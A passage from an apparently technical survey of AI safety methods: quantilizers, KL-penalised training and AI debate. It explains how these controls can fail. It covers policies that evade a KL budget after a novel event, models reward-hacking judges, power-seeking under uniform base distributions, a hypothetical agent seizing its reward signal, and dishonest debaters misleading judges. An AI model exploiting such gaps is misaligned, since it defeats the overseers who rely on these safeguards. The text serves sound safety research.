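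The same inequality limits what a quantilizer can achieve. If a person would find the cure for a disease once in a billion tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would find it at most once in 100 million tries. MIRI accepts that this kind of restraint reduces the benefits of very capable systems as well as the risks.

Taylor also wanted to improve on satisficers, agents that settle for any action above some threshold of utility. A satisficer may well pass its threshold by building a maximiser. A quantilizer can do this at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. This bound protects people as long as humans rarely hand tasks to powerful optimisers, so the protection weakens as people delegate more work to AI systems.

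### Why no other rule does better

Taylor proved that the quantilizer gets the highest expected proxy utility of any rule that meets the cost bound. If a rule gives some action more than 1/q times its base probability γ(a), and the hidden cost falls on that action alone, the expected cost is more than 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution. A rule that meets the bound for every possible cost must therefore give each action a probability of at most γ(a)/q. Under that cap, a designer maximizes expected proxy utility by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as allowed until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

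Designers who want a better trade-off therefore need to know something about which actions cause harm. Someone who knew about the pedestrians could rule out the park and send the robot round the ring road every day, delivering 100 parcels without harm. Some variants of quantilization cut off the top of the ranking, which makes sense if the proxy gets rapidly worse towards the extremes. Without such knowledge, cutting off the top is risky, because the ring road might have been the dangerous route.

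The theorem also counts against some obvious compromises between imitation and optimisation. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers algorithms that give each action a weighted sum of its proxy score and its resemblance to human behaviour, and then choose the action with the highest total. Such an algorithm makes one action certain. If people spread their choices evenly over a billion actions, it has made that action a billion times as likely, and any hidden cost attached to it grows by the same factor. (Penalties based on KL divergence, which developers use on language models, apply to the whole distribution, but they limit an average departure from it and not the largest one.)

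### Choosing q

The bound doesn't tell designers which q to use. For the delivery robot, the results are as follows.

| q | Chance of driving through the park | Expected parcels | Expected hidden cost | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 85.0 | 1 | 84.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 90.0 | 2 | 88.0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 100.2 | 10 | 90.2 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 102.0 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 120.0 | 1,000 | −880.0 |

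Armstrong drew diagrams of the ways this can go wrong. If q is too high, the quantilizer includes many mediocre actions and does little better than a person. If q is too low, all the actions left above the cut are harmful. Here q = 0.1 is the best setting, but the designers can see only the column of parcels, where the numbers keep increasing down to the last row.

In Armstrong's third case, no value of q helps, because the proxy is high only where the cost is high. Suppose the back streets have a hidden cost of 15 and the ring road one of 30. Every route that scores better on the proxy than the usual roads is then actually worse than they are, so each reduction in q makes the robot's true performance worse, even though the cost bound still holds. Armstrong thinks the main problem in this case is that the designers have chosen a terrible proxy.

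He also considered taking every action whose score is within some percentage of the best score, instead of the top fraction of the distribution. That lets in fewer mediocre actions but makes it easier to end up with only harmful ones. For the robot, the only route within 10% of the best score goes through the park. A more promising idea was to ensure that a safe action scores well. Designers could ask for a single paperclip, cap the utility at one, and leave the necessary steel and tools nearby. Since a person could see how to make a paperclip from these, many safe plans probably rank near the top. This works for tasks that people already know how to do.

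### Hidden benefits

Taylor's bound assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out can only be bad. Carey drops that assumption. He splits true performance into an explicit reward U (the proxy) and an implicit reward I (everything else). He assumes that people's behaviour is adequate, meaning that I averages at least −k over their actions. For the delivery drivers, k is 1. He then asks what each strategy can guarantee when I is as unfavourable as these assumptions allow.

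If the implicit reward of an action can never exceed some number c, a quantilizer guarantees at least

(expected U under the quantilizer) − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

With c = 0 and q = 0.1, the robot is guaranteed 100.2 − 10 = 90.2, as in the table. But suppose drivers on the slower routes check on elderly customers, which is worth 1 and which the proxy also omits. People's average of −1 could then include a loss of 19 on every route in the top tenth, because 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 19 = −1. The quantilizer picks only from those routes, so its guarantee falls to 81.2, less than the 84.0 guaranteed by copying the drivers. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 still guarantees 87.0, but if the hidden benefits could be as large as 10, no q below 1 would guarantee as much as copying.

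Carey then assumes the reverse, that hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, and a quantilizer no longer offers the best guarantee. If no route can have a hidden loss above 10, maximising guarantees at least 120 − 10 = 110, and the designers should maximise. If losses can reach 1,000, maximising guarantees only −880, and they should copy the drivers. As Carey words the theorem, every strategy can fall below the guarantees for both maximising and copying. This can't be right, because copying always achieves its own guarantee. The proof supports the weaker claim that no strategy guarantees more than the better of the two, which is enough to make quantilizing pointless here.

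If losses and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, only imitating people guarantees a limit on how far the average outcome can fall below the human average. Any other strategy takes some action more often than people do and another less often. If the first action carries an enormous loss and the second a benefit that offsets it in the human average, the human average is unchanged, but the strategy's average can be made arbitrarily low.

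How serious this is depends on the task. Taylor had already warned about ordinary actions with very high or very low expected utility. A person's decision to stop and chat, for example, may turn out wonderfully or terribly decades later through a long chain of consequences. For the person these possibilities roughly cancel out, but a superintelligent system might be able to predict them, and its choices could then keep most of the harm in the base distribution while losing the good that balanced it. In an open-ended job with effects on the whole world, hidden benefits and losses have no obvious limit. A parcel-delivery robot fits Taylor's assumptions better, since its designers can plausibly list most of the good it does and worry mainly about harm. Carey's trials in three simulated games gave mixed results that did not follow the theory closely.

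### Many decisions in a row

The bound applies to a single choice. If the robot makes ten choices and quantilizes each with q = 0.1, any given sequence of ten can be up to 10^10 times as likely as it is when people choose. A disastrous sequence that people produce once in a trillion tries could then occur once in a hundred.

Designers can avoid this by treating the whole sequence as one action and quantilizing once, but then the agent achieves less. In a simple game, a player names two numbers between 0 and 1 and scores their sum. People pick both numbers uniformly at random and average 1. An agent that quantilizes each number separately with q = 1/8 picks at random among numbers above 0.875 and averages about 1.88. If it instead quantilizes the pair with q = 1/8, it picks at random among pairs that add up to at least 1.5 and averages about 1.67. Quantilizing the pair can multiply a hidden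 cost by up to 8, compared with up to 64 when the numbers are chosen separately.

If the harm from a sequence is the sum of the harms from its steps, quantilizing each step is fine, because each term, and therefore the total, grows by at most a factor of 1/q. Taylor gave an example where this assumption can be dangerous. A trading agent buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution gives each option a probability of one half. A computer records the trades as zeros and ones and, after a million of them, runs the file as a program. No single trade can become more than twice as likely as before, yet an agent that planned the whole sequence could write a dangerous AI and set it running. Quantilizers that choose each trade separately have no reason to do this, but limiting each trade to twice its base probability doesn't rule it out.

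Vanessa Kosoy found a middle course for agents that move between a finite number of states. Kosoy attaches the hidden penalty to states instead of sequences, and compares how much time the agent and a reference policy (for example a person) spend in each state. The guaranteed value of a policy is

(average reward) − η × (largest ratio of the agent's time in a state to the reference policy's time there)

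where η is the average hidden penalty under the reference policy. Suppose people spend 90% of their time on ordinary roads, with a reward of 1, and 10% on the ring road, with a reward of 2. An agent that divides its time equally spends five times as long on the ring road as they do. If η is 0.05, this guarantees 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25, against 1.1 − 0.05 = 1.05 for copying people. If η is 0.2, it guarantees only 0.5, and copying guarantees 0.9.

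Kosoy proved that the best such policy never needs information about the past. Under ordinary discounting of later rewards, it depends only on the current state, and a computer can find it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. So quantilizing over many steps is not much harder than ordinary planning, and the factor of ten billion disappears. The result assumes that the agent knows how the world responds to its actions and that the harm belongs to individual states. In the trading example, a description of the state that leaves out the file can't represent the harm at all. One that includes the file has about 2^1,000,000 possible states, so even an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in that number would take far too long.

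### Where the base distribution comes from

Whether a quantilizer avoids harmful plans depends on its base distribution. MIRI gives the example of a system told to reduce cancer, which could do so by making people die of something else first. A quantilizer is unlikely to choose this plan if the base distribution makes it much less probable than ordinary plans. A base distribution that gives every possible plan the same weight doesn't do this.

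The natural source for the base distribution is a model trained to predict people, but it isn't clear what such a model should output. A very accurate one might predict that a person in a given situation will almost certainly do X, which would leave the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. A less accurate model gives a wider spread, but that spread reflects the model's mistakes as much as the person's real range of behaviour. One suggestion is to vary the situation slightly and collect the different predictions, for instance by reordering the options, or by imagining that the person had just thought of a random word or felt a little colder. This seems sensible in most cases, but imagining that the person felt colder makes the choice worse if the decision is whether to wear a jacket.

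Results on power-seeking make the choice of base distribution look even more important. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the earlier counting argument about optimal policies to agents that don't maximise. A decision procedure is retargetable from shutdown to staying on if, whenever the rewards make the agent more likely to shut down than to stay on, some reshuffling of those rewards makes it more likely to stay on. If there are always n distinct reshufflings that do this, at least n times as many reward assignments favour staying on as favour shutting down. The theorem covers any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of the outcomes, including one that picks the worst outcome.

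It also covers quantilizers with a uniform base distribution. In the earlier example, the agent ends up off, in room A or in room B, and rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these states in six ways. If q is 2/3, the agent picks at random between the two best states, so it shuts down half the time when "off" is one of them and never when "off" is the worst. Two of the six assignments therefore favour staying on, four are neutral, and none favours shutting down.

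Now suppose people choose "off" 98% of the time and each room 1% of the time, with q = 0.1. Even when "off" is the worst state, the top tenth of the distribution consists of the rooms' 2% and another 8% from "off", so the agent shuts down four times out of five. It favours shutdown under all six assignments, so it is not retargetable. This is one of the exceptions that Turner and Tadepalli list. The human base distribution therefore keeps a quantilizer from seeking power, and settling for less than the maximum does not help by itself.

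The effect of a uniform base distribution also depends on what it ranges over. A uniform distribution over muscle movements would make a quantilizer useless, just as turning a steering wheel at random puts the car in the nearest ditch. A uniform distribution over outcomes would give it reasons to survive and gather resources, just as driving to a random destination requires a working car and a living driver. Turner and Tadepalli don't claim to have proved that anyone will build such agents. But their result is a reason to avoid uniform base distributions regardless of any forecast about AI, since anyone can check the six cases.

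### A few bits of optimisation

One critic rejected quantilizers because they resemble restricting how much an AI can output, a familiar and unpopular safety measure. The critic claimed that a quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimiser that has to describe its strategy in log2(1/q) bits. This limit is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and about 20 bits for q = one in a million.

Suppose a fixed pseudo-random generator lists strategies at random. About one in every 1/q of them belongs to the top fraction q, so the first of these probably appears near position 1/q, which takes about log2(1/q) bits to write down. An optimiser with that many bits, plus a constant number to describe the generator, can therefore do as well as the quantilizer. Conversely, if the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, the best short strategy has enough probability to fill the top of the quantilizer's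 list.

This argument helps show how little optimisation a moderate q allows, but it is much weaker as an argument against quantilizers because it compares the two agents' scores and ignores how much harm they do. Two bits are enough to name any of the delivery robot's four routes, and an optimiser with two bits always drives across the park, while the quantilizer with the matching q of 1/4 does so 0.4% of the time. The second half of the argument also fails for a human base distribution. People don't choose routes by the length of the description, and the quantilizer's protection comes from that difference.

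### Training one

When q is not too small, a quantilizer is simple to build in principle. For q = 0.1, the system can draw a thousand actions from a model of human behaviour, score them, and pick one of the best hundred at random. With q = one in a million, this method needs millions of samples for every decision, so designers would want the system to search for good actions more directly. Ordinary training doesn't produce a search that keeps the cost bound, because the bound covers every possible hidden cost and nobody can write those costs down as a training signal.

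One proposed solution is to train a second system alongside the agent. This system either learns a cost function that makes the agent look as bad as possible relative to the base distribution, or bets on whether a given action came from the agent or a person. Both approaches are close to existing methods for learning from demonstrations. However, the agent is then safe only against costs the second system can learn to represent, whereas Taylor's bound was valuable because it had no such restriction.

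Another option is to rank recorded human demonstrations by the proxy and train a network to imitate the best ones, as Carey did. With 400 demonstrations, the top 1% is four, which is very little to learn from. The network also only approximates the distribution it is trained on. Under Carey's version of the theorem, a strategy's worst case can be arbitrarily bad if the strategy gives any probability to an action that the base distribution excludes. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a network that occasionally does something no person would do, however closely it imitates people the rest of the time.

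There has been little progress on how to train a quantilizer. One of the people behind a proposal for risk-averse AI called this an open problem in a recent discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group. That proposal gives an AI diminishing returns from additional resources, which has the advantage of fitting ordinary expected-utility maximisation. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page also treats the quantilizer more as a theoretical tool than as a design that engineers could build.

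### Bounded, not broken

Nobody has found a counterexample to Taylor's bound, and its proof is short enough that nobody will. For utility indifference, by contrast, the coin and arm counterexamples showed that the design doesn't achieve what it was supposed to. Taylor's original paper also listed the quantilizer's main weaknesses: its dependence on the base distribution, repeated decisions, and ordinary actions with extreme consequences. Carey and Kosoy later turned the last two into precise conditions. The comparison with a bit-limited optimiser and the result about uniform base distributions, also by other people, limit what one should hope for from a quantilizer but don't contradict the theorem.

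Quantilizers are most convincing for narrow tasks that people already do safely and where doing somewhat better than a typical person is useful. Even then, designers must know that people are safe enough. If they use q = 0.01 and accept a one-in-a-million chance of disaster per decision, people must cause that disaster less than once in 100 million actions. Establishing this with 95% confidence from records alone would require about 300 million recorded actions without a disaster.

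## Keeping a policy close to an imitation of a trusted one

Quantilizers are hard to train, but many language model developers use a similar idea. They take a model that has learned to predict human text and train it further to earn reward, minus a penalty for departing from the original model. The trained model should then rarely do things that people rarely do.

### The penalty

The penalty uses KL divergence. For a policy π and a starting policy π₀,

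KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) × log2(π(a)/π₀(a))

This divergence measures how much more likely π makes its actions than π₀ does, averaged over the actions π takes. It is measured in bits, and each bit is a doubling of the likelihood. The divergence is infinite if π sometimes does something that π₀ never does. Swapping the two policies can change its value.

Drivers cross the park on one trip in 1,000, so the policy of a delivery robot that always crosses it diverges from theirs by log2(1,000), or about 10 bits. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes each action it keeps ten times as likely, a divergence of log2(10), or about 3.3 bits.

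The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual training objective, which is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β × KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x))

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's response, r is its score, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The score usually comes at the end of the response, while the penalty adds up token by token (a word or part of one).

The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the score r is 1 if a response passes some check and 0 if it fails. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, as β shrinks, the best policy approaches the starting model restricted to responses that pass. If a tenth of the starting model's responses pass, each passing response becomes ten times as likely. This restricted model is a quantilizer with q = 0.1,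 so the cost bound holds.

The protection is weaker with graded scores. Of all the policies within 3.3 bits of the drivers, the one that delivers the most parcels crosses the park 31% of the time, compared with 1% for the quantilizer. In general, with a budget of b bits, an event that has probability p under π₀ can reach a probability of at most (b + 1)/log2(1/p). With 10 bits, a one-in-a-million event can become slightly more likely than not.

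Other measures of distance can be worse. Total variation distance counts how much probability has moved, not where it went. A robot allowed to move 10% of the probability would move all of it from the slowest route to the park, and it could also move it to a route that no driver ever takes.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) wrote in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty, but that is no longer true. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, because it slows training and may not improve results. Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping it is riskier when the score comes from a learned model or an AI judge.

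### Close to the imitator, far from the person

The starting model only imitates the people whose behaviour the designers trust, and Cohen and colleagues show that a policy can stay close to this model without being close to the people it imitates.

Suppose the trusted person never acts, and an imitator acts 1% of the time. The divergence from the person to the imitator is log2(1/0.99), or 0.014 bits, so the imitator is excellent by the usual standard. If the trained policy also acts 1% of the time, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes does what the person never does. For a single decision, a policy that always acts has a divergence from the imitator of only log2(100), or 6.6 bits.

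If the imitator is Bayesian, this penalty does not necessarily build up over many decisions until it stops the policy. Suppose the imitator considers two rules for how the person behaves. Under the first, the person never acts. Under the second, the person never acts until event E, then acts at every step. The imitator gives the second rule a probability of 2^−20, about one in a million. Both rules predict the same behaviour before E, so no observation before then can change that probability.

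After E, a policy that acts at every step incurs a 20-bit penalty for its first action. The imitator updates on this action as if the person had taken it. Because the action is impossible under "never act", the imitator then assigns probability 1 to the switching rule, and so to every later action. These actions add nothing to the penalty, so the total is 20 bits whether the policy acts once or a million times.

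### Theorem 1

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction. It considers every computable rule and gives a rule whose program is n bits long a prior weight of 2^−n, so simpler rules start out more probable. The proof goes as follows:

1. Pick a target v just below the highest expected utility the agent could achieve. A program can search for a policy that beats v. Call that policy π*.
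2. Take any program ν that the imitator considers as a model of the person. Write a new program, ν′, that runs ν until E happens and π* from then on.
3. ν′ is longer than ν by at most Δ bits. These bits describe the utility function, E and a number that sets the search's target, plus a fixed amount of code. The prior weight of ν′ is therefore at least 2^−Δ times that of ν.
4. Until E happens, ν and ν′ make the same predictions, so the data can't change this ratio.
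5. This is true of every ν. When E first happens, programs that run π* therefore hold at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight, and the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that π* gives it.
6. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is then never more than Δ, so π* costs at most Δ bits of KL divergence over the rest of the agent's life.

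If Δ is 20, an agent can copy the imitator exactly until E happens, then maximise its reward while diverging from the imitator by about 20 bits in total. Over a million actions, that averages 0.00002 bits per action. The proof doesn't depend on what the person does, so it applies even if the person would never behave this way.

Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because an agent can secure it permanently only by taking control of the reward signal from people. If so, a penalty meant to keep people safe must at least rule out near-maximal reward, and a lifetime budget above Δ doesn't. The theorem doesn't prove that π* is harmful.

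Twenty bits is a convenient example, but it is less than three characters of ordinary code. Cohen and colleagues call the fixed part of Δ small, although it has to cover a search tree and Bayes' rule, which could take thousands of bits in a normal programming language. That would exceed a model's 20-bit budget for one conversation. An agent allowed 0.01 bits per action would have 10,000 bits over a million actions, which would probably be enough.

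### Why more data barely helps

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. It matters only because an event has to be new, and the simplest events may already have happened. So more data doesn't necessarily justify a larger budget, even though it makes the imitator more accurate in familiar situations.

However much data an imitator has seen, some simple event has yet to happen. "Step 10,000,000" is a new event for an imitator that has seen nine million steps. After a hundred times as much data, "step 1,000,000,000" is a new event, and writing 10^9 instead of 10^7 takes hardly any more code. Proposition 2 shows that the length of the shortest description of an event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the amount of data and the logarithm of that logarithm.

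The simplest future event may be too far away for an agent that runs only briefly to reach. But a new step count is only one kind of novelty. Cohen and colleagues point out that self-driving cars keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### How far trained networks fit the proof

No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and a neural network doesn't keep a list of programs weighted by length. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that networks generalise well because they approximate this preference for short programs. Cohen and colleagues don't assume this is true. In their trial with a language model, the trained policy incurred only a small penalty for switching to a simple behaviour unlike a person's, but the trial didn't test whether near-optimal policies are simple in general. They also say that current systems are too weak to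 show the full failure.

The direction of the divergence is a problem even without Solomonoff induction. Training a model to predict people minimises the divergence from the people to the model. This penalises the model heavily for ruling out something people do, but hardly at all for giving a little probability to something they never do. A safety argument needs both errors to be small.

So the theorem is weak evidence about what today's models will do after an unfamiliar event, but a much stronger objection to assuming that a KL budget makes a capable agent safe. Anyone who claims that it does has to explain why the imitator would rule out what the person would never do, and better prediction alone doesn't explain this.

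### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Their imitator comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda. The imitator keeps a set of the most plausible models of the person it imitates, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help.

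Suppose one plausible model of a driver assigns a 90% probability to turning left and 10% to turning right, while another assigns 60% and 40%. The imitator turns left with probability 60%, turns right with probability 10%, and asks the driver the other 30% of the time.

If the true model of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a budget that limits the first also limits the second. If the person never does X, a policy with a finite budget never does X either. In the earlier example, the switching rule can make the imitator ask for help after E, but it can't make the imitator act, because "never act" gives acting a probability of zero.

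The set must be wide enough to include the true model. If the designers set the threshold for inclusion below δ times the true model's prior weight, the set includes that model at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, for any δ above zero that they choose. A program that describes a person would be very long, so its prior weight would be tiny. The threshold would have to be tiny too, which would make the set enormous, and the imitator might then ask a great many questions. In theory, the probability of asking still tends to zero, because the sum of its cubes over all time is finite.

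Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might be a start, but they are reluctant to rely on such a collection where a catastrophe is possible, because it might miss a plausible model of the person.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give a related method that a computer can run. It draws a response from one of several models, chosen at random, and compares the probabilities that all the models assign to that response. Suppose there are three models and the designers assume that at least two are safe. The method accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest probabilities divided by the average of all three. It never accepts a response that only one model would produce. After R failed attempts, it stops and returns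 nothing.

The chance of an unsafe response is then at most R times the average for the two safest models. With R = 10 and an average risk of one in a million, it is at most one in 100,000, as with a quantilizer at q = 0.1. The designers don't need to know which models are safe or define an unsafe response. But even harmless language models may have output distributions that overlap very little, in which case the method usually returns nothing. It also only filters responses and doesn't search for better ones.

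Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove a more optimistic result for an agent that can ask a mentor for help and apply the answers to similar situations. Under standard assumptions, the agent's total shortfall in reward and its number of questions both grow more slowly than time, even when some mistakes are permanent, so it asks for help less and less often.

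Asking for help doesn't settle how an agent should do things that no person can do. In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter says that people can sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if they wouldn't take the steps towards it themselves. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method could limit superhuman performance, and claim only that it offers a route to systems that are decently superhuman and not catastrophic.

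### What a small divergence establishes

A KL penalty wouldn't be sufficient even with a perfect imitator. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the proxy as true utility plus an error, and shows that whether the penalty works depends on how often the error is extremely large. Suppose that under the starting policy the error exceeds a million once in a trillion responses. A policy that produces such responses once in 1,000 raises its average score by at least about 1,000, yet its KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.03 bits. The other 99.9% of its responses are unchanged, so true utility may hardly improve. If very large errors are rare enough and independent of true utility, true utility does rise.

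*ARMOR* (2026) points out that the penalty discourages a model from producing responses that are unlikely under the starting model, but not from dropping good ones. A model can therefore come to rely entirely on a shortcut that the starting model already uses occasionally. If the shortcut makes up a thousandth of the starting model's responses, the penalty for using it every time is 10 bits. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1 all exploited their judge to a similar degree.

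Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) explain in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* why no choice of weight can reliably fix this. Suppose an automatic checker accepts answers A and B, but only one is correct. The training record is the same in either case. An update that makes B less likely reduces errors if A is correct, but makes a correct answer less likely if B is. The penalty depends only on the policy and the checker, so it can't guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers. Moya and colleagues therefore add audits, in which someone checks some of the accepted answers for correctness.

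Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, add that at the exact optimum for a pass-or-fail check, wrong answers make up the same share of accepted answers on each prompt as they did in the starting model. Actual training can change this share, because an update for one prompt also affects others. In a small multiplication model, the average share fell from about 13% to 2.5% when the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16%, though it varied widely between runs.

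A divergence measurement also covers only the prompts used to make it. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard inequality to show that the rate of unsafe responses can change by at most √(κ/2), where κ is the average divergence in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). An average divergence of 0.02 nats therefore limits the change to 10 percentage points.

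Latif and colleagues trained a model with a safety instruction in front of every prompt and tested it without the instruction. The penalty applied only when the instruction was present, so the bound does not cover the model's behavior in the test. A model could behave exactly as before on every training prompt and still behave completely differently on other prompts.

The bound also needs the divergence for whole responses. In one of their runs, the logged figure stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token, and responses averaged nearly 800 tokens. If that figure is accurate, the divergence adds up to about 1.5 nats per response, which would allow the unsafe rate to change by as much as 87 percentage points even on the training prompts. The logged figure is only a rough estimate, though. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) notes that developers usually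 estimate divergence from sampled responses and cut off extreme values, which introduces an error that more data doesn't remove.

### When an approximation voids the guarantee

Cohen and colleagues found no error in the mathematics of KL divergence. If the starting policy were the trusted person, any action the person never takes would carry an infinite penalty. But designers have to start from a model trained to predict the person, so the guarantee applies to the model rather than the person.

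Quantilizers have the same weakness when their base distribution comes from a model of people. If a quantilizer treats everything it does after E as one action and q is 2^−20, it could follow the switching rule every time.

A designer who replaces part of a scheme with an approximation should therefore check which errors the proof can tolerate. Here the imitator may give an action too little probability, which lowers performance or leads to more questions, but it must give forbidden actions zero probability. A low average prediction error doesn't show that the imitator meets this condition.

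## Debate and false arguments whose error neither side can find

An AI system that imitates people or learns from their corrections depends on people who can recognize a good action. Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check directly. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue about the answer in front of a human judge, who only has to decide which system said the most true and useful things.

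### The proposal

The game has four steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. The judge reads the debate and picks a winner.

Developers would train one model to play both sides, much as AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. A second model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts, so people don't have to read every debate. After training, the model can give its answer without a debate.

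The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

A complete comparison of Alaska and Bali would be a huge tree of points and replies, and this debate followed only one branch. But if Alice had a better objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it, so the branch is evidence about the rest of the tree. Similarly, an amateur who can't judge individual Go moves can still learn which of two professionals is stronger by watching them play and counting the score.

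Debates stay this short because a debater wins by showing that a single claim in the opponent's argument is false. The debater therefore has to know which claim to attack.

Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each picture, and it recognised 59.4% of the digits when those pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest program took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if the dishonest one could change its answer during the debate.

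### What a judge could settle in theory

To estimate how far debate could extend a judge's abilities, Irving and colleagues modeled the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, it can solve the problems in the class P. Given an answer and evidence it can check, it can settle the problems in NP. With two debaters who play perfectly, it can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

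For example, suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks a half where her count is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left.

| Range that Bob challenges | True number of primes | Alice's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 6 | 7 |
| 9–16 | 2 | 3 |
| 13–16 | 1 | 2 |
| 15–16 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 |

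The judge checks that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. For the primes up to 2^100, a number with 31 digits, the debate needs only 100 halvings. The judge does some addition and tests one number. If Alice's first claim is true, Bob has no winning reply.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that, for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Suppose Alice evaluates a circuit with about a million logic gates and writes down the output of each one, and Bob points to a gate that Alice got wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to identify the gate and three more for its output and two inputs, 23 in total.

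These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob beat Alice by knowing the exact number of primes in every range, which takes an enormous calculation for ranges up to 2^100. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the honest side may have to simulate an exponential number of steps. Irving and colleagues presented the complexity classes only as an analogy and did not expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. They hoped that a capable model would have shortcuts for many hard problems, and that debate would let it justify the results to a person one small piece at a time.

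### Debates between people

Language models in 2018 could not argue well enough to test this, so a team at OpenAI used people. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the experiments they ran in the second half of 2019. Debaters who had studied the problems in depth stood in for a highly capable AI, and judges who knew little physics stood in for its overseers. One debater defended the right answer and had to be honest, while the other defended a wrong answer by any means the rules allowed. The debaters were team members and contractors, and the first judges came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Many online workers read carelessly, so the team later accepted only judges who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly. These judges also had to get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

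The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader must say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

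In the first debates, the two sides took turns writing short texts. These debates did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. After each failure, the team tried to describe the problem precisely and then changed the rules to remove it.

Dishonest debaters often pretended not to understand a question, or asked a new one to steer the debate away from the weak part of their argument. The new rules made each debater set out a few separate claims and let the opponent object to any of them. The next round covered one claim and one objection to it, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

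Some dishonest arguments contained only true claims that together suggested a false conclusion, so there was no false claim to attack. The team added a question to every round about which answer the round's claims supported better, and debaters could argue about that instead of attacking a claim.

A dishonest debater who got to choose the next topic could also keep returning to the same question, so that the debate never reached anything the judge could check. To prevent this, the team made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the topic. An honest debater who knows where the error is regains those points by exposing it, while a dishonest one keeps losing points without finding one.

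Uncertain claims needed a different scoring method. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and a dishonest debater says 99.99%, the dishonest debater looks better 98% of the time. The team therefore scored debaters by how much the outcome favoured one forecast over the other. The overconfident debater then gains 0.03 bits when the claim is true and loses 7.6 bits when it is false, an average loss of about 0.12 bits.

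### Cross-examination

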